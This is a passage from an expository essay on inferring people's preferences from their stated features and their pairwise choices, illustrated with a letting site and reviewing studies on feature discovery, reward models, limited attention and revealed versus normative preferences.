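| Round 4 | Combinations of three principles | 76.8% |
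| Neural network | | 76.8% |

The final model matches the network, and a person can read every term in it. But the starting model already achieved 96% of the network's improvement over guessing, so there was little left to find. In the first round, the residuals pointed to only two of the six contrasts. The researchers took the other four from the list that the game's designers had used to construct the dilemmas.

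A more important limit for the letting site is that both models received the same recorded features, as in the kidney study, so the researchers could find only new ways of combining those features. The site would have to give the network the whole listing to discover the bar under apartment A.

The method also needs a lot of data. In the earlier Moral Machine paper, the network overtook the readable models only at around 100,000 decisions, but the letting site has 3,600 for training. One solution is to use a network that already predicts human choices. *Centaur* (2024) presents such a network, trained on the results of many psychology experiments, and applies the method to an experiment with fewer than 100 participants.

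In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) then automated the search for principles on the same kind of task. Participants judged which of two products was better from the ratings of four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers gave a language model the readable model's code and the choices that Centaur had predicted noticeably better, and asked it to rewrite the code. After five rounds, the readable models fitted almost as well as Centaur on average, and the best fitted slightly better. One of the best gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, a strategy between following that expert alone and adding up all four ratings. The researchers measured fit with a score that penalises extra parameters, not on held-out choices, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new choices. Again, the language model could only recombine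 four features it already had.

### Finding features in text

With chatbot replies or apartment listings, somebody has to read the options to see what the disagreements have in common. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have a language model do the reading. It compares two texts at a time and writes down how they differ and which one has more of each quality. A second step groups these descriptions into shared features. A statistical model then gives every text a score on every feature, assuming that the language model is more likely to mention a difference when it is large:

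P(feature mentioned) = σ(|gap| + habit)

P(first text has more, if mentioned) = σ(gap + position bias)

Here σ is the logistic function, the gap is the difference between the two texts' scores on a feature, and "habit" is the language model's general tendency to mention that feature. The researchers use a smooth version of |gap|. When the language model doesn't mention a feature, that is also evidence, because the two texts probably differ little on it. The researchers then drop features whose scores are mostly estimation error.

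The first test of the method used 200 artificial cover letters with 16 planted relevant features, such as years of experience. The method recovered all 16. A stronger language model that read all the letters at once and listed the features directly found 13, at less than a tenth of the cost.

The harder test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The method found 29 features of replies in 300 exchanges, including concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone, and 16 of them passed the reliability filter. The researchers then predicted which reply had changed the poster's mind in each of 800 held-out pairs. They scored the features in two ways. In direct scoring, a language model rated each exchange from 0 to 10 on every feature. In comparative scoring, it compared each new exchange with 16 earlier ones, and a Bradley–Terry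 model turned the results into scores.

| Features | Number | Direct scoring | Comparative scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All discovered features | 29 | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| Reliable discovered features | 16 | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Listed by a language model with no data | 16 | 61.3% | 61.1% |
| Listed by a language model from a sample | 42 | 59.9% | |

For comparison, 3,205 features from earlier research reached 63.8%, a numerical summary of the text reached 61.6%, and the length of the reply alone reached 59.3%. The discovered features are easy to read and predict about as well as the numerical summary, which is hard to interpret. But each figure has a margin of error of about three points, and a language model that had never seen the data proposed features that did almost as well. So before starting a search, the letting site could take the easier step of asking a language model what renters might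 care about and adding the answers to the list.

Movva and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the difference between two replies using a few of 32 learned features. They then had a language model name each feature from five examples. The features missed about a third of a reward model's improvement over chance.

Both methods look for any features that predict choices, including ones people have already stated. To search the residual, the site would first remove what the stated features explain. Xia, Xu and Shi did something similar in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), with a chatbot trained on rubrics. Its total score kept rising, while its score for communication style levelled off. After they removed the part of the style score that other dimensions could predict, the remainder clearly fell. They read the replies behind the fall, decided that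 the chatbot was becoming less concise and readable, and scored the rubric items about conciseness separately. Those scores also fell. This check is useful but weak, because many things change together during one training run.

### Is the name right?

Suppose Ana's residual is high for apartments on upper floors. The site could call the missing feature "floor" or "view", and either would predict her choices, although she cares only about quiet. Anyone who studies fifty surprising cases can find something the cases share, and a language model can suggest dozens of candidate features in a minute. If the site tests, at the usual 5% significance level, 100 features that don't predict her choices, about five will pass by chance.

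A newly named feature should therefore be tested on comparisons that played no part in suggesting it. Agrawal and colleagues recruited about 2,000 new people and published their predictions in advance. One prediction concerned criminals, whom participants seemed to exclude from the rule that humans come before animals. The new participants chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often than each of the other humans in all 18 comparisons. Another experiment tested whether people excuse children for crossing illegally unless an adult is with them. The results matched three of the four differences the researchers had predicted and seven of the eight cases where they had predicted no difference.

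The criminal experiment worked well because only one thing about the human changed. The site could do the same by showing renters two versions of a listing that differ only in noise level. Changing one thing at a time is harder with free text. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of why reward models scored one reply above another. It added the named behaviour to the losing reply, which should raise that reply's reward, and removed it from the winning reply, which should lower that reply's reward. Explanations from GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. An explainer trained on the results of such tests did better, but still passed both less than half the time.

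These were explanations of reward models, and people's preferences may be easier or harder to name. Some failures may also have come from the editing, since rewriting a reply can make it worse in ways unrelated to the named behaviour. A builder can estimate that effect by rewriting some replies without changing the behaviour. Even so, the result suggests that a plausible name for a difference between two texts is more likely to be wrong than right.

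The site can also ask Ana whether noise matters to her. A yes is weak evidence on its own, because people readily agree that sensible-sounding features matter. Movva and colleagues checked their features against 5,000 explanations that annotators had written for their choices. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being explained, but 33% also matched at least one of a random set of inactive features. The site should likewise mix noise with decoys, features that sound as reasonable but don't predict Ana's choices, and see whether she picks noise.

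Asking a person about a feature is most useful when their choices can't show whether they care about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table, passing a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The system names the uncertain feature and asks her for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. People gave more informative demonstrations after this prompt than without guidance. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection of uncertain features to choose new comparisons instead of requesting demonstrations.

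Naming a feature can also make people give it more weight. To detect this, the site can show Ana pairs that differ in noise, some before it first mentions noise to her and some after. If noise affects her choices only afterwards, mentioning it probably created the effect. If noise affects her choices from the start but she denies that it matters, it may still be the right name for the missing feature, since the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were also influenced by position but denied it. It would still be unclear whether the site should give noise any weight.

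## When should stated features be overruled by choices?

Suppose Ana says that light matters a lot to her, but her choices barely depend on it. If the site's only goal is to predict which apartment she will pick, it should use whichever weight predicts best on held-out comparisons. If the goal is to find her a home, or to train a system that will act for her, it should use the weight she would endorse after thinking it over. Held-out accuracy is evidence about that second weight but doesn't settle it, because a model can predict choices that come from oversights as accurately as choices that reflect her preferences.

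### Combining statements with choices

For prediction, the site doesn't have to pick a winner. It can treat the stated weight as a prior, meaning its estimate before it has seen any of Ana's choices, and move towards the fitted weight as her choices accumulate. If the errors in both numbers are roughly normal, the best combination is an average in which each number counts in inverse proportion to its squared error:

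combined weight = (s / σₛ² + f / σ_f²) / (1 / σₛ² + 1 / σ_f²)

Here s is the stated weight, and σₛ is how far people's true weights typically lie from their stated ones. The fitted weight is f, and σ_f is its standard error.

Suppose Ana's stated weight for light is 1.0 with a spread of 0.5, and her fitted weight is 0.2 with an error of 0.4. The combined weight is (4 × 1.0 + 6.25 × 0.2) / 10.25, or 0.51. Sixteen times as many choices would cut the error to 0.1. If the fitted weight stayed at 0.2, the combined weight would be (4 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.2) / 104, or 0.23.

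We can also express the value of Ana's statement as a number of choices. In the simplest case, only the weight on light is unknown, the apartments in each pair differ by one unit of light, and she is about equally likely to choose either one. Estimating the weight with an error of 0.4 takes about 25 comparisons, and an error of 0.1 takes about 400. Her statement, with its spread of 0.5, is as informative as about 16 comparisons.

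The site can estimate the spread from other renters. If their stated and fitted weights typically differ by 0.64, and the fitted weights have an error of 0.4, the spread is √(0.64² − 0.4²), or about 0.5. The site can also try several spreads and keep the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. With a spread of zero, it would use only the stated weights, while a very large spread would make it rely almost entirely on the choices.

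Ana's stated and fitted weights must be on the same scale, so the site should first fit one multiplier for all her stated weights. Otherwise it will mistake inconsistent choices for indifference to light. The formula also assumes that everyone's statements are about equally reliable. If a minority of renters give useless answers, a very large gap between a renter's two weights suggests that she is one of them, and the site should move to her fitted weight faster than the formula does.

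### What feature answers add early on

Stated features are most useful when people have made few choices. Basu and colleagues' feature queries ask people which trajectory they prefer and which feature was responsible. They tested these queries in a driving simulator with seven features, including speed, lane position and distance from other cars. They simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights and asked each up to 40 queries. Feature queries brought the learned weights closer to the true ones than asking for the preference alone. This held even when the simulated users made mistakes at rates estimated from a pilot study.

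Letting users answer "I don't know" also helped. In a test with one set of true weights, the probability that the algorithm gave to weights close to the true ones rose from about 0.6 to at least 0.8. But when the algorithm also accounted for possible "I don't know" answers in choosing its queries, that probability fell to 0.23.

The researchers then recruited ten students with driving experience, who answered 20 queries of each kind. For ten new traffic situations, each student compared the best trajectory under the reward learned from comparisons alone with the best one under the reward learned from both kinds of answer. They chose the trajectory from the combined reward 74% of the time. Ten people is a small sample, and each combined query collected two answers instead of one. However, the students judged what the car would do, which is better evidence of endorsement than a model's ability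 to reproduce their earlier answers.

Peng and colleagues asked for even more about each pair. In a mushroom-picking task with six features, participants chose the better mushroom, said which was better on each feature, and described the features that mattered. Each of the 36 participants answered 30 queries, with 12 people assigned to each of three query formats. With the same number of pairs, the full set of answers produced more accurate rewards than choices alone, especially when few features mattered. But the researchers had given participants the reward function and taught them to calculate scores from it. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently people can communicate a preference they know exactly, but doesn't test whether people know their own preferences.

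Participants who gave all three kinds of answer did not take significantly longer than those who only chose. Oddly, those who skipped the descriptions but still compared every feature did take longer. With 12 people per group, the study is too small to show much about effort.

Forgotten features can do a lot of damage here, because the method creates extra comparisons by swapping the values of features that people don't mention. If Ana mentions one feature out of six and forgets noise, the method can create up to 31 extra comparisons, 16 of which swap the noise levels and keep the same winner. Giving the weight of each unmentioned feature a wide prior centered on zero would be safer, because Ana's later choices could then correct it.

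### What would the person endorse?

Even when the site is acting for Ana, it has good reasons to let her choices overrule her statements. People sometimes invent explanations, as in the choice-blindness experiment, or forget things that matter to them, as the MBA students did. A site that followed Ana's list exactly would put her above the bar.

But choices can also misrepresent what people want. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, which explain what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It describes four companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. Six months after joining the company, between 25% and 43% of employees were in the plan if they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% if they were enrolled automatically and could opt out.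 Employees had the same options under both systems, so their participation can't be a simple measure of how much they wanted to save.

Passive choice is one of five warning signs that Beshears and colleagues list, along with complexity, limited personal experience, marketing, and benefits and drawbacks that arrive at different times. Apartment hunting can involve all five. For example, many people seldom move, landlords choose the photographs, and a renter who falls for a bright living room may then have a long commute every working day.

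A person's choices can even contradict one another when effort and benefits come at different times. Suppose a task takes 4 points of effort and brings 6 points of benefit later, and a person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. Well in advance, she values the task at −2 + 3 = 1 and plans to do it. When the time comes, she values it at −4 + 3 = −1 and doesn't do it. Her plan and her refusal are both choices, so a rule to follow her choices doesn't determine which one to follow.

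This doesn't mean that statements should overrule choices. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those said they would save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues argue that economists should give self-reports some weight but not take them at face value. They suggest comparing self-reports with other evidence, such as the choices people make when there is no default or after they have gained experience. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, mostly because they are still learning to avoid them. A letting site could similarly give more weight to the choices Ana makes after visiting a few apartments.

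Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether the guest would like a refill or would be grateful if the bowl disappeared. Their mathematical model applies the same idea to someone browsing an online feed. Her thoughtful side decides whether to visit and, after each item, remains interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, she still can't leave as long as her impulsive side wants another item, which happens with probability p each time. Each item is worth v on average to the thoughtful side while it is interested, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. If she visits,

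expected number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, she views 5 items on average and gains 5 points. If the platform finds content that holds her interest longer, so that q rises to 0.875, she views 8 items and gains 8 points. If it instead finds content that is harder to put down, so that p rises to 0.75, she also views 8 items but gains only 2 points. Her sessions would keep getting longer as p rose to 5/6, but above that, visiting would leave her worse off and she would quit.

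Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is a value judgement, and someone could reasonably object that the impulsive side is part of the person too. But even a platform that accepts this judgement can't tell from session length whether it is serving those preferences.

### Near-ties and hidden differences

Pairwise choices have a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, modifies the Bradley–Terry rule to allow for limited attention:

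log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

Δ is how much better A is in the person's considered judgement. The attention multiplier β is the share of this difference that affects her choice. The default term η is a pull towards one option for another reason, such as its position on the screen. All three can vary from pair to pair. The ordinary Bradley–Terry rule assumes that η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

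Suppose Ana picks the first apartment 52% of the time in each of two pairs. In one pair, the first apartment is 0.1 points better, and she takes in the whole difference. In the other, it is 2 points better because the second apartment is above a bar, but the listing mentions the bar only in the small print, and she takes in just 5% of the difference (β = 0.05). The log odds are 0.1 for both pairs, so an ordinary reward model treats both as near-ties.

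More choices of the same kind won't separate β from Δ, because the probabilities depend only on their product. Once η is unknown as well, any set of rewards can fit any set of choice probabilities. Comparisons recover Ana's considered rewards, apart from their overall scale, if her attention is the same for every pair and nothing else makes her favour one option. If some apartments have better photographs, a single score may still fit all her choices perfectly, but part of that score will come from the photographs.

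Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Ana, on reflection, values apartments X, Y and Z at 2, 1 and 0. She picks X over Y 60% of the time, X over Z 60% of the time, and Y over Z 88% of the time, because Z's main flaw is obvious next to Y. She favours the better apartment in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair ranks Y above X because Y beats Z so often.

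Limited attention is also a problem when combining statements with choices. If light is worth 1.0 to Ana, but only a fifth of the difference in light affects her choices when she skims listings, her fitted weight will settle at 0.2. As she makes more choices, the combined weight will approach 0.2 too. That weight is right for predicting her choices between listings but far too low for choosing her a home, and sixteen times as many quick choices would only make the estimate more precise, without correcting it.

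It isn't clear how large these effects are in practice. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two language models. If one score per model explained the votes, then for any three models X, Y and Z, the log odds of X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X would add up to zero. Departures from zero made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and differences between voters or prompts could also have caused it. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, the excess was no longer significant.

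Response times might provide some of the missing information. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. But the bars were easy to see, whereas a renter can decide quickly because she missed the small print. A more direct test is to show Ana the same pair again with the noise level in large type. If her choice changes, the original near-tie may have hidden a difference that matters to her, although the large type could also make her overrate noise.

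### Four kinds of conflict

Sometimes a stated feature gets a fitted weight of zero. Before dropping light from Ana's model, the site should check that the apartments in her pairs differed in light, that it measured sunlight properly, and that the error in the fitted weight is small enough to rule out the weight she stated. It should also check that the residual term hasn't absorbed the effect of light. If the weight is still zero, the site can show her more pairs with the hours of sun clearly displayed.

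If Ana still ignores light, the site can compare the consequences of each possible mistake. Under the original weights, it would recommend an apartment that costs €80 more a month for each extra hour of sun. That wastes her money if she doesn't care about light, but if she does, dropping light leaves her in a dark apartment. A cautious compromise is to use light only to choose between apartments with similar scores until she has answered a direct question about it.

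An unstated feature with a large fitted weight could be something that Ana forgot, or something she would rather not be influenced by. The site should first vary that feature alone, to confirm that it affects her choices and isn't just correlated with something else that does. Then it should ask whether she wants it to count. She would probably want to add an apartment's noise level to her stated features, but not its position in the list. The site should then keep list position in the model while fitting, so that its effect doesn't distort the other weights, and leave it out when scoring apartments. The large weight on response length in the PRISM data could be of either kind, so a builder should compare long and short replies with the same content before rewarding length.

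Some influences shouldn't count, even if a person's choices reveal them. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose which charities should receive donated food. They left the charities' types and addresses out of the comparisons because these can suggest the race, gender or age of the people served and invite biased answers.

Now suppose Ana says she wants a large apartment, but her fitted weight on floor area is negative. The site should check for a coding error and for a drawback that large apartments share, such as being far from the centre. It should also consider the strength of the evidence. A stated weight of 1.0 with a spread of 0.5 leaves only a 2% chance that the true weight is negative. Combining this with a fitted weight of −0.2 with an error of 0.4 raises that chance to about 20%, so the site should still assume she wants a large apartment.

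If the reversal persists in pairs that differ only in floor area, averaging the two weights is a bad idea, because it can produce a number near zero that matches neither what Ana says nor what she chooses. The site can use the negative weight for predictions but should ask her before acting on it. Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments give people advice they are free to ignore when different measures of their interests agree, and withdraw when the measures disagree. A letting site can't fully withdraw, since leaving floor area out gives it a weight of zero. But it can show Ana both large and small apartments and let her set the weight herself.

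Safety features need the most caution because they rarely vary. Suppose Ana says that a smoke alarm is essential, and 1% of apartments lack one. Only about 2% of random pairs will include one apartment with an alarm and one without, so her 36 training pairs will contain 0.7 such pairs on average. Her choices will therefore provide almost no evidence of how much weight she gives to alarms. Many fitting methods pull uncertain weights towards zero, which will make her look indifferent to alarms. Testing the model without the feature won't help either, because removing it can change held-out accuracy by only about two points, even if Ana would never live without an alarm.

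The site should keep Ana's stated requirement and build extra pairs in which only one apartment has an alarm. An even split in her choices on those pairs isn't a good reason to drop the requirement. Xing advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety-relevant pairs, where people are most likely to have missed something. Wrongly giving alarms zero weight can also do more damage once the site starts searching for high-scoring apartments. If landlords who skimp on alarms charge lower rents, apartments without alarms will be more common among the site's recommendations than among its listings. A minimum standard is safer than a weight in this case. A fire would also endanger the neighbours, so the decision shouldn't depend on Ana's preferences alone.

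### Letting people choose between the models

If a conflict remains after these checks, the site can show Ana both models and ask which it should use on her behalf. Lee and colleagues did this with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Donors, volunteers, charity workers and the nonprofit's staff built models of who should receive each donation, based on eight factors such as travel time, local poverty and the time since a charity's last delivery.

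Participants first made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of randomly generated charities, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers. Participants then wrote their own scoring rules. Thirteen of them later made another 50 to 100 choices, which the researchers used to update the fitted models.

Fifteen people completed the process and chose between a model fitted to their choices and one based on rules they had written. Before deciding, they made 50 new choices to test both models. A researcher then showed them graphs of the two models without saying which was which, and went through every test case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the fitted model, and five chose their own rules. For the 14 people with test results, the fitted models predicted 83% of the new choices on average, and the written rules predicted 78%.

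Not everyone decided on accuracy alone. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules, although they matched only 76% of his choices and the fitted model matched 90%. He believed that policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers. An employee of the nonprofit wrote rules that favoured poorer areas, but her choices gave more weight to travel time. She liked using the rules to push herself beyond day-to-day concerns, but she chose the fitted model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The other four people who chose their own rules thought the rules weighed important factors better and left out unimportant ones. Some fitted models had learned patterns that participants disagreed with, such as giving larger charities more points.

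The ten-to-five result doesn't show that people generally prefer models based on their choices. For many participants, the fitted model was the one they had updated last, so it was closer to their current thinking. The participants also volunteered several hours, which few renters would do. A letting site could ask only about conflicts that change its recommendations. It could show Ana a few pairs of apartments on which the two models disagree, and let her answer "neither" or "it depends".

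This kind of review may change the preferences it is supposed to uncover, and Lee and colleagues saw signs of this. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger charities and sometimes smaller ones, decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter, and then tried to follow that decision in the next round of choices. The researchers welcomed such changes because they had designed the process to help people reach a settled view. They also found that the format influenced the result. Writing rules seemed to encourage idealistic thinking, while choosing between charities made people think about real organisations and practical limits.

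Feature queries may have a similar effect. In the pilot study by Basu and colleagues, people compared trajectories much more consistently when they also had to name the feature responsible for their choice. The estimated consistency coefficient was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without them. The questions may have made people think harder, but the algorithm also chose different pairs for the two methods, and the pairs shown with feature queries may have been easier to compare.

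If the review changes Ana's mind by making her notice the bar, her new preference is better informed than her old one. Beshears and colleagues give extra weight to informed choices for this reason, but they warn that some education is little more than marketing. A letting site that earns a percentage of the rent would profit from convincing Ana that her choices show she doesn't mind paying more. The choice-blindness experiment suggests that some people would accept such a description and even find reasons for it.

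The site can test for this by hiding which model is which, showing them in random order, and asking again a few weeks later. It can also have some renters repeat their comparisons without seeing either model, to measure how much their choices change without a review. Occasionally, it can show renters a stranger's model in place of their own and tell them afterwards. If renters approve the stranger's model about as often as their own, the site shouldn't treat their approval as endorsement.
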